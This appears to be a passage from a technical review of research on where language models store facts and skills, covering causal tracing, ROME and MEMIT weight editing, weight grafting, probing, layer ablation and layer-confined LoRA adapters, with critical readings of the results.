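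A bigger problem, which tracing shares with patching, is that a restored activation may already contain the city, or it may only identify the landmark and leave later layers to look the city up. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by restoring an activation at the last subject token while freezing the MLP outputs above it at their corrupted values. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. So the answer depends on something the MLP layers in between do to the name. They may be retrieving the city or only working out which landmark the tokens refer to.

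Meng and colleagues favoured retrieval. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They call these layers "middle", but the peak in GPT-2 XL is near the border between the early and middle thirds of the network, and the layer they edited in GPT-J, layer 6 of 28, is in the early third.

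### Rank-one editing

To test this idea on the weights themselves, they built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP layer has two weight matrices. Multiplying the stream by the first matrix and applying the nonlinear function gives an activation for every neuron. The second matrix, $W$, turns these activations into the layer's output. ROME treats the whole list of activations as a single key $k$ and the output $Wk$ as its value. A key here is therefore a pattern across all the neurons in the layer, whereas in the usual key-value picture each neuron has its own key.

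Suppose an editor wants to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first computes a key for the Space Needle, $k_*$, by running the model on the name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the neuron activations at the name's last token. It then uses gradient descent to search for a value, $v_*$, that will make the model answer "Paris", putting trial vectors in place of the layer's output without changing any weights. A penalty discourages vectors that alter how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

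The last step is to change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$ while the keys already in use keep their values as far as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the old keys and the columns of $V$ their values, ROME minimises $\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2$ under the condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

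where $C=KK^{\top}$ records which keys are common and which tend to overlap. To derive this, assume that $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as possible, so that $WC=VK^{\top}$. Imposing the condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $\hat W C = VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $(\hat W-W)\,C=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. Nobody has the full list of old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

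The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this property can reveal the edited layer. The editing method needs only a matrix that maps inputs to outputs, so *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) could apply it to Mamba, a type of language model without attention layers.

The formula also gives the side effects. Any other key $k$ receives a share of the change equal to

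$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

A two-dimensional example shows what this means. Let the output have one coordinate for Seattle and one for Paris, and let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac13\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (0.8, 0.6). Both keys produce (1, 0), which means Seattle. The editor wants the Space Needle to produce (0, 1) instead, a change of (−1, 1). With the identity matrix for $C$, the formula adds this change to the first column of $W$ and leaves the other column alone:

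$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac13\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

After the edit, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. But the market's key now produces (0.2, 0.8), so the model places the market in Paris too. The market received 0.8 of the change meant for the Space Needle because its key has a component of 0.8 in the direction of the Space Needle's key. The edit would not have changed the output for a subject with the key (0, 1).

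The matrix $C$ is supposed to prevent this. Suppose the sample of old keys contains the market's key nine times and (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. Then $C$ is no longer the identity, and the market's share of the change drops from 0.8 to 0.19, which leaves it in Seattle. But the key (0, 1), previously unaffected, now receives −1.02 of the change, slightly more than the full change in the opposite direction. So the formula protects common keys partly by disturbing rare ones. The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, since real keys have thousands of coordinates and can overlap far less. Even so, the subjects most at risk are those whose keys resemble the edited one and seldom occur in the sample.

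Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, a set of false statements they compiled. After 7,500 separate edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was paraphrased. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model kept the old answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also taught the model the false statement every time, but only 40.4% of the similar subjects then kept their answers. After ROME made Pierre Curie a physician, the model described him in new text as the inventor of the first vaccine, so the edit had changed more than one word. The edits worked in only one direction, so changing where the Space Needle is does not change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

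"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tests ROME at each layer and token. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing maps. The paper takes this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

An extension called MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once. It adds the new pairs to the old ones in a single least-squares problem, so it can compromise between them, whereas ROME forces the new value exactly. Shi, Chen and colleagues, in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2025), give the update as

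$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ the differences between the desired outputs and the current ones, and $C_0$ the statistics of the old keys. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers. With three layers, the lowest makes a third of the required change, the next makes half of what is left, and the top one makes the rest. When Shi and colleagues put 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of success, paraphrases and similar subjects. ROME, applied to one fact after another, scored 50.3.

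### Testing whether tracing predicts edit success

Meng and colleagues compared averages, which can agree even if tracing doesn't show where to edit a particular fact. Hase and colleagues individually traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of the effects peaked at layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of 4 to 9 where ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They then edited every fact at nine different layers and tested whether edits worked better at layers with stronger tracing effects.

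The tracing effect was a poor predictor of the rewrite score. The correlation between them was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. A regression on the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks. ROME did well at every layer but the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the gap between that layer and the others. The gap arises because ROME writes the new fact at the last token of the subject, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. This has nothing to do with where the fact is stored. Nearly all the edits at other layers were close to perfect, so there was little variation left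 for tracing to predict.

The conclusion about tracing holds despite this objection, because paraphrase scores varied more and tracing hardly predicted them either. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase scores, and tracing added 2.4 points. Hase and colleagues separately examined 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added only 0.2 points to the explained variance in rewrite scores for these facts, where it should have helped if it were a useful guide. The conclusion was the same for a different model (GPT-2 XL), for a different set of facts, and for a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

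Inserting a false fact might be a poor test, since a new fact could be stored anywhere, whereas deleting an old one should depend more on where it is stored. Hase and colleagues therefore tested fact erasure on 489 facts. In this test the editor lowers the probability of the true answer, for example "Spain" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The choice of layer explained 85.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 85.8%, a difference well within chance. For MEMIT the figure was 92.5% with or without tracing. These results suggest that tracing a fact first does little to help remove it, although the score measures only whether the model stops giving the answer, which suppressing the fact would also achieve.

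Tracing helped a little in one artificial task, where the editor had to make the model give the true answer even when noise was added to the subject's name, as in tracing itself. With fine-tuning, tracing improved the prediction of edit success by about 3 points, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Their summary is "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The edit to layer 3 of the toy network worked this way, with the new neuron outweighing the +1 for France that layer 2 kept adding.

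An edit below the original fact is harder to explain this way, because the layers above it receive a changed input. Hase and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, saying that a transformer's layers can't be freely rearranged without badly damaging it, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite when they conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. They wrote that the order of layers can change with little effect on behaviour. Yet both papers cite the same 2021 study of the language model BERT in support.

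ROME's search for $v_*$ may resolve some of this. Gradient descent takes all the layers above the edit into account, so it can find a vector that makes them produce "Paris". This shows that the edited layer has enough influence over the answer, but not that training would ever have put the fact there or that the layer could store thousands of facts this way. Hase and colleagues left the override hypothesis for others to test, and they warn that their results cover only short prompts about simple relations, in models of up to 6 billion weights.

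In their view, tracing still shows where a forward pass carries information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights will alter the answer. If those are different questions, a successful edit cannot confirm a tracing result, so the claim that facts are stored in the middle layers loses some of its support.

### Subject tokens, relation tokens and the final token

Before causal tracing, Dai and colleagues found what they called knowledge neurons in BERT, a model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. They used gradients to score how much each MLP neuron contributed to a correct answer. The high-scoring neurons were mostly in the top layers, which agrees with the depth hypothesis. They checked the result by raising or lowering the neurons' activations, which made the model more or less likely to give the correct answer.

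Dai and colleagues' method differs from tracing in ways that could explain the difference in depth. A neuron close to the output can raise the score of "Seattle" directly, so its gradient is easy to detect, while a neuron in layer 5 that helps to identify the Space Needle acts through the layers above it. Meng and colleagues tried a gradient method on GPT-2 XL and got scattered maps that showed no special role for the last subject token. They also tested knowledge neurons as an editing method, and the new answer scored higher than the old one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the unedited model. This test used a different kind of model from the one Dai and colleagues studied, so it is stronger evidence against the editing method than against their finding about BERT.

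The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because the tracing maps also showed a strong site in the late layers, at the final token. Facts may well be in the early layers at the subject and in the late layers at the end of the prompt, so a claim about which layers hold them needs to specify the token position.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) describes such a sequence. In the lower layers, the model adds a broad range of related information to the subject's last token, mostly through the MLPs. For the Space Needle, this *enrichment* might include Seattle, towers and tourism. Attention in the middle layers then extracts the item needed to answer the prompt and moves it to the final token.

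Shi and colleagues looked for the same stages in LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model, using 10,000 prompts. At each layer, they applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream, as if that layer were the last, and recorded how highly the true answer and the false one they planned to insert ranked. In the low layers, only the true answer rose noticeably at the subject token. In the middle layers, both answers rose at the final token, as though attention were bringing in anything that fitted the relation. In the high layers, the true answer gained probability and the false one dropped in rank, so these layers seem to help determine which answer the model gives.

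If both stages matter, editing both might work best. Shi and colleagues put 10,000 false facts into LLaMA-7B by editing the low layers, the high layers or both.

| Layers edited | Combined score | New answer wins | Also wins in paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 85.9 | 99.8% | 85.4% | 75.7% |
| Low only | 84.1 | 98.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| High only | 66.3 | 89.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% |

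Adding the high layers helped slightly, but editing them alone was clearly worse on every measure, including the protection of other facts. Under the depth hypothesis, that protection should be the main advantage of a late edit. However, these edits install new answers, and deleting old ones could work differently.

The token that an editor targets also determines which other facts the edit damages. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Relation Also Knows* (2025), found that when ROME changed the citizenship of the footballer Marco Reus to British, the model's other answers about him also shifted towards Britain. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the name comes before "citizen", and a token cannot draw on later ones, so the key at the name identifies Reus but not the question. When Liu and colleagues edited one fact about a subject in GPT-2 XL and then asked about a different one, the model ranked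 the right answer above the newly inserted word in only 41.1% of cases.

Their own method edits layer 36 of 48 at the last token of the relation ("of" in this example), where the stream contains information about both the person and the question. This raised the figure to 78.5%. But the keys for different people's citizenship are similar at that token, so edits spilled over to other people instead. Only 35.1% of similar subjects kept their original answers without a constraint to protect them, and 68.6% did with it, compared with 76.0% for ROME. Success on paraphrases fell from 96.4% to 71.5%, and the generated text became more repetitive. As in the two-dimensional example, an edit at either position also affects neighbours with similar keys, and the editor can only choose which neighbours. Someone removing a private person's address may be able to tolerate damage to other facts about that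 person, but not to other people's addresses.

### Grafting weights from a fine-tuned model

The residual stream accumulates the outputs of earlier layers, so restoring or replacing an activation cannot separate what a layer retrieves from what it passes on. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing weights instead of activations.

Weight grafting combines two copies of a model, one from before fine-tuning on new facts and one from after, by switching between their weights from token to token. Suppose fine-tuning has taught the model that Zendaya co-starred with Timothée Chalamet, and the prompt is "Zendaya co-starred with". If the fine-tuned weights process only "Zendaya" and the original weights process the rest, a correct answer means that the model added the new fact to the residual stream at her name and that the original weights could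 read it from there. If the fine-tuned weights process only "with", a correct answer means that the model retrieved the fact at that last token, because the weights that processed her name were never trained on it.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1 on 1,000 invented film credits, each written in ten ways. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most probable next tokens. When they used the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token, all four models did nearly as well as with the fine-tuned weights everywhere. When they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places, accuracy was close to zero. For some models and sentence forms, one of the two places alone was enough. Nief and colleagues call the route through the name *enrichment*, after Geva and colleagues, and the route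 through the last token *recall*.

This is stronger evidence than tracing, since it tests whether the chosen weights are both sufficient and necessary. But grafting at the name replaces every layer at that token, so it does not show that enrichment happens early. The evidence for that still comes from the older experiments.

For recall, Nief and colleagues did narrow down the layers. They used the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A co-starred with B" generally does not learn to complete "B co-starred with". They trained one copy of the model on the credits in both directions. They trained another only in the opposite direction to the test, which taught it the form of the task but not the answers. They then moved weights from the first copy into the second, at the last token only. Moving just the MLP layers and the attention output matrices, which turn what attention has gathered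 into a vector for the stream, worked nearly as well as moving all the MLP and attention weights. In Llama 3 and Gemma, moving the MLP layers and output matrices from only the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance.

So late layers can hold specific facts, much as the depth hypothesis predicts, at least when the facts come from fine-tuning. The same facts can also be available at the subject's name. An edit that disabled recall in the late layers might therefore leave enrichment working, and vice versa. Finding one route reveals little about the other, which may be one reason the results of tracing and editing disagree so badly.

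The balance between the routes depends on the model. Recall was much stronger in Llama 3 and Gemma than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment of the four. The original tracing experiments mainly used GPT-2 XL, so their emphasis on the subject token may partly reflect the choice of model. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, but the models differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

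Their results differ slightly from those of Geva and colleagues, who found that disabling attention harmed factual recall more than disabling the MLP layers. The two findings are compatible because attention has to bring the name to the last token, so removing it breaks the answer whether or not attention stores the fact.

Invented film credits in fixed templates are a narrow test. In a more natural test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with five rewritten versions of each. Grafting at the name and the last token together again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, but grafting at either one alone was less effective. Facts from pretraining could be distributed differently, since they may appear in thousands of contexts over a much longer period. The method also does not carry over directly to those facts,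 because there is no original copy of the model without the fact to graft from.

### Choosing a layer to edit

If tracing is a poor guide, editors need another way to pick a layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked whether the choice has to depend on the fact. They edited each fact at every layer of three models, using a refined version of ROME, to find its best layer. They then compared the results at those layers with the results at the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset, which they call a *golden layer*.

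Using the golden layer worked almost as well as using the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL produced 98.7% of the target tokens correctly with the golden layer, compared with 100% with the best layers. The gap was statistically detectable in most of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but it was usually small. It was widest on a set of biographical passages, where the golden layer reached 83% against 89% in GPT-2 XL, and 85% against 93% in Gemma 3. Golden layers chosen on a tenth of the data also worked on the rest.

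This fits the idea that a good layer for editing depends more on the path facts take through a model than on where any one fact is stored. All facts about named subjects must pass from the subject's token to the end of the prompt through the same attention layers. An edit tends to work if it comes after the model has identified the subject and before those layers have finished reading from the subject's token. Given the findings of Hase and colleagues, editing success cannot show that knowledge is unevenly distributed over the layers, although Datta and colleagues interpret their results that way.

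The best layer to edit also depends on the goal of the edit. The table gives the best layers for CounterFact, counted from 0. "Related questions" are questions that require a step of reasoning from the new fact.

| Model | Layers | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Other subjects unchanged | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 18 | 18 | 47 | 15 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 4 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
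| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these differences between layers mean little. In LLaMA 2, editing layer 2 produced 99.7% of the target tokens and editing layer 4 produced 99.95%, so either layer works for the edited prompt. In GPT-2 XL, editing layer 47 changes other subjects least, probably because it is the last layer, where an edit at the subject's token hardly affects the output. The paraphrase result for Gemma 3 is more convincing, since late layers were also best on a second dataset, and layer 40 was again the best of them. Editing Gemma 3 at the early-to-middle layers recommended for GPT-2 XL would therefore miss the layers that work best for paraphrases.

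Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also proposed a shortcut based on gradients. For each layer $L$ they compute

$$\phi_L=\sum_i \nabla_{L}\,\mathcal{L}(\text{old answer}_i)\cdot\nabla_{L}\,\mathcal{L}(\text{new answer}_i)$$

where $\nabla_L\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights, and the sum runs over a small sample of planned edits. They choose the layer with the highest score, after discarding outliers. A high score means that the layer's weights strongly affect both answers, and they prove that, to a first approximation, it limits how large a change the edit needs. The score therefore measures how much influence a layer has, without any claim about where the old fact is.

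In GPT-2 XL, the gradient method beat causal tracing on a combined score in 11 of 12 combinations of editing method and dataset, by about 2% on average, and it ran 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. The choice of layer mattered more in some models than in others. On a set of factual questions, edits at randomly chosen layers produced 85% of the target tokens in GPT-2 XL and 82% in Gemma 3, compared with 99% and 95% for edits at layers chosen by the gradient method. In LLaMA 2, both produced about 96%.

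Some researchers now choose which layer to edit without causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, for example, used ROME at the default layer of a standard editing toolkit. For GPT-2 XL, this is probably adequate for changing an answer, but it doesn't show which layers still contribute the old one.

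## Words, facts, rules and procedures compared by layer

The depth hypothesis also places general competence in the early layers. Studies of wrong labels and single facts hardly test this claim, because each follows one kind of knowledge. Studies that compare several kinds within one model give it mixed support. Probes can detect grammar in the early layers, and models stop working without their first layers, but arithmetic and bracket matching can depend on a single layer in the middle of the model or well past it. New facts are easier to train into the late layers than the early ones, while new words are usually easier to train into the early layers, even though both are arbitrary pairings that a model has to learn by rote.

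### Reading grammar and meaning from BERT

The idea that language models handle simple things first comes largely from probing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed the 24-layer version of BERT for eight kinds of information about a sentence, including parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). They froze BERT's weights so that training the probes would not change BERT. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

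For each task they trained a series of probes. The first saw only the word vectors that enter layer 1, the next also saw the output of layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. If $S_\ell$ is the score of the probe that sees everything up to layer $\ell$, that layer's contribution is $\Delta_\ell=S_\ell-S_{\ell-1}$, and the average depth at which examples come right is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell}\Delta_\ell}$$

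For example, if the score rises by 8 points at layer 2 and by 2 more at layer 12, the average depth is (2 × 8 + 12 × 2)/10 = 4.

Across the layers, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. A 12-layer BERT gave the same general order. Syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while some kinds of meaning were spread over nearly all of them. *BERTnesia* (2021) describes a similar split in the literature, where studies agree that parts of speech emerge in the lower layers but report conflicting results for meaning.

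Part of this order may only reflect how easy the tasks are. In one test set, the word vectors alone were enough to get 89% of the part-of-speech tags right, before any BERT layer had processed them. The order is also an average, and individual sentences can differ from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city. They relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team) only after the semantic roles had become clear, so a higher-level decision corrected a lower-level one.

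Newer models don't divide up by layer in quite the same way as older ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites evidence that Llama and OLMo move from surface features to abstract ones at earlier layers than older models. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for boundaries between levels of language and found very sharp ones in Qwen1.5-14B. But in Llama-3-70B, the confidence intervals for the boundaries were 59 to 60 layers wide, about three quarters of the network.

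Tenney and colleagues warn that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it. Writing grammatical text also takes more than recognising nouns. For example, a model might mark a noun as plural in layer 3 and choose the matching verb form in layer 20, but a probe for plural nouns would point to layer 3.

Probes can mislead about facts and reasoning too. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* tested whether probes could read the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from three models' activity before the models began to answer. On science and biomedical questions, the probes improved through the middle and late layers. On logic and maths questions, they stayed close to chance in two of the three models. Those models may still be able to reason but not have worked out the answer yet, since models usually do that while writing. The result for factual questions doesn't show that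 late layers store the facts, because attention may only have delivered them there. Early-layer activity also differed between benchmarks, but the differences shrank once every prompt ended with the same word.

### Removing one layer at a time

To test how much each layer matters, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream. They did this for every layer of Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). Accuracy on maths problems fell by 60 to 80% without layer 23 in Qwen, or without layer 15 or 18 in Llama. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10 to 30%, and no layer stood out. The same layers were critical for maths before and after several kinds of further training, which suggests that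 pretraining had fixed their role.

So a general competence depended heavily on one or two middle or late layers, while specific facts depended on no particular layer. This looks like the reverse of what the depth hypothesis predicts, but facts may only appear to be spread evenly across layers because of the backup sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found.

The results for the first layers fit the hypothesis better. Without layer 1 in Qwen, or the first two layers in Llama, the models could not produce coherent text. But every later layer depends on the output of these layers and was trained with that output present. The collapse therefore shows that the first layers are indispensable, but not whether the rules of grammar are in them or in later layers.

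Answer length also weakens the comparison between maths and trivia. Suppose that removing a layer gives each token a 1% chance of ruining the answer. A one-token answer then fails 1% of the time, but a 100-token solution fails about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The layer would look critical for reasoning even if it contributed only a little to every kind of task.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, dealt with this by giving the models 200 small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large errors, so those layers matter for the arithmetic itself. Removing layer 23 of Qwen also led to many unbalanced brackets in code, although the text stayed mostly fluent. Matching brackets is a clear case of general competence, and here it depended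 on a layer in the last quarter of the network.

The lost abilities were also hard to restore. Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers and then retrained all the remaining weights on maths solutions that the intact model had written. Llama's accuracy on the same kind of problem rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Deleting late layers to remove specific knowledge could therefore also remove general competence that is hard to rebuild.

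The scoring method can change which layers seem to matter. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on one set of exam questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the listed options, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also greatly reduced performance. Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are in shallow layers and that reasoning relies on deeper ones. But most of their evidence on knowledge and retrieval comes from comparing probabilities, while most of their evidence on reasoning comes from written answers, so the contrast could come partly from the scoring. The large drop for retrieval, up to 80 points, was also on a task of looking up the value that belongs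 to a key, which is rather different from recalling a fact about the world.

Lower scores don't always mean lost ability. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tested models on problems they could solve before 50 or 60% of their individual weights were removed. In a 7-billion-weight model, removing 60% instead of 50% raised the share of answers that never ended from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share of finished but wrong answers hardly changed.

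Other studies point to different layers. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, in models that handle images and text, skipping late layers harms reasoning most. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the middle layers show the strongest signs of combining information, while the outer layers mainly preserve and pass on features of the input. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work in which skipping layers in the second half had less effect than skipping layers in the first, and which found no sign that the later layers combined partial results.

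*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) assigns 15 layers between 3 and 25 to recall, and only layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning. Disabling the components that specialised in recall lowered performance by 15% on factual recall and 2% on linguistic puzzles. Disabling those that specialised in reasoning lowered it by 14% on the puzzles and 3% on recall. The two abilities therefore seem partly separable, but they don't divide into early and late layers.

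Some researchers nevertheless treat it as settled that early layers hold general competence. In *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified the MLP value vectors most closely tied to each of 525 Wikipedia topics in 20 models, and switched them off. They left the first five layers alone because they thought damage there could ruin basic text generation. In models that knew more, the harm was more specific to answers about the chosen topic, with a correlation of 0.92 between knowledge and selectivity. That is encouraging for targeted edits, but the experiment can't show whether the first five layers also hold facts.

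### Five kinds of learning in small adapters

Removal studies compare tests that differ in length, format and difficulty. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, instead taught one model five kinds of new material in a common format and varied which layers could change. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it. Up to a scaling factor, the new matrix is

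$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. Their number, $r$, is the rank of the adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. ROME's change to a single matrix has rank one, so a rank-8 adapter amounts to up to eight such changes, although ordinary training finds them.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B. The confined adapters covered an early, a middle or a late window, each a quarter of the network (8 of its 32 layers), and a fourth version covered every layer. The five tasks each had 25 invented items, such as these:

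- Word: "daxel" means bird.
- Fact: the capital of Norvessa is Lumo.
- Policy: if a request for an email names no recipient, ask for one.
- Causal rule: opening Valve A lowers the temperature.
- Procedure: a device is ready only after setup, activation and verification.

A new word may take fewer examples to learn than a policy, so Ramnauth and Scassellati set the number of training examples for each task at the point where full-depth training had nearly stopped improving. This was 8 examples per item for facts and procedures and 10 for the rest.

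The table gives three scores in the order defined here, in per cent, averaged over three training runs. *Acquisition* is accuracy on direct questions and paraphrases, such as "What is a daxel?" *Transfer* is accuracy in new contexts, such as working out what built the nest in "The daxel built a nest." *Boundedness* is accuracy on questions where the model should not apply what it has learned, or should reject a false version of it. For instance, it should say that a daxel is not a chair, and it should not ask for a recipient when the email is to Maya.

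| Task | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 99.7 / 84.9 / 39.7 | 97.2 / 40.6 / 68.0 | 86.4 / 50.7 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 55.0 / 33.7 |
| Facts | 89.6 / 82.0 / 33.3 | 32.4 / 20.4 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 35.3 / 46.9 | 52.1 / 63.1 / 57.1 |
| Policies | 94.0 / 94.2 / 89.6 | 84.1 / 88.2 / 73.1 | 88.0 / 90.4 / 85.8 | 93.1 / 87.6 / 64.2 |
| Causal rules | 100.0 / 80.2 / 50.0 | 93.5 / 55.1 / 28.4 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 50.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 / 44.7 |
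| Procedures | 82.7 / 68.7 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 33.8 / 44.0 | 75.6 / 62.4 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 / 82.0 |

The contrast between words and facts matters most for the depth hypothesis. Early adapters learned nearly all the words but only a third of the facts, and late adapters learned facts better than adapters in either of the other windows. This difference appeared even though "daxel" and "bird" are as arbitrary a pair as Norvessa and Lumo. One possible explanation is that an early adapter only has to make the vector for "daxel" resemble the one for "bird", which the later layers can already process. Those layers have no existing link from Norvessa to Lumo. If so, the best depth depends partly on whether the knowledge is specific or general, and partly on how much of the task the frozen layers can already do.

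Learning a word is also different from being able to use it. Early adapters transferred words worst, scoring less than half as high as full-depth training. For policies, late adapters were the best of those confined to one window of layers at producing the right action, while middle adapters were better at withholding it when it didn't apply. For causal rules and procedures, the middle window had the best transfer of the three windows, though full-depth training did better still. The gap for procedures was small enough to be chance.

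A model can score well on boundedness by overusing the "nothing applies" answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati checked how often the models gave that answer wrongly. Late adapters labeled a finished procedure incomplete in 8.3% of cases, so some of their 82% boundedness score probably comes from a bias toward that answer. The models never made the corresponding mistake on causal rules.

### Controls, noise and other models

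The full-depth adapters had four times as many trainable weights as the confined ones, which could explain why they usually did better. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore ran two controls with equal numbers of trainable weights. One raised the rank of the confined adapters from 8 to 32, and the other cut the rank of the full-depth adapters from 8 to 2.

Late adapters learned 52% of the facts at rank 8 and 50% at rank 32, so extra capacity in those layers didn't help. Full-depth adapters at rank 2, with the same total capacity as a late adapter at rank 8, learned 87%. Late layers may be the best single window for a new fact, but adapting them alone works much less well than adapting the whole network. This fits the earlier evidence that models can retrieve a fact by more than one route.

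For words, one control reversed two of the main results. When full-depth adapters had rank 2, early adapters beat them on transfer, 64% to 53%, and lost to them on boundedness, 46% to 51%. Part of the reversal came from changes in the early adapters' own scores, although these adapters had rank 8 in eight layers both times. Their transfer score rose from 41% in the main experiment to 64% in the control, and their boundedness fell from 68% to 46%, while acquisition stayed at 97%. Such large differences between nominally identical set-ups make the early adapters' transfer and boundedness scores on words unreliable. Ramnauth and Scassellati say that the main patterns largely persist under the controls, which seems right for acquisition but overstated for transfer and boundedness on words.

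The reported confidence intervals don't capture this problem. Ramnauth and Scassellati computed them by resampling the results of three runs. The chance that a resample contains only the lowest result is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. They do advise treating their p-values as descriptive.

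They then repeated the experiment with four more models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Late adapters beat early ones on the transfer of facts in all five models, by margins from 8 points in Gemma to 63 in OLMo. Middle adapters also beat early ones on the transfer of procedures in all five, although the margin in Gemma was only 1.3 points. Early adapters beat late ones at learning words in four models, but in Qwen they were 47.7 points worse, so the advantage of early layers for words does not hold for all transformers.

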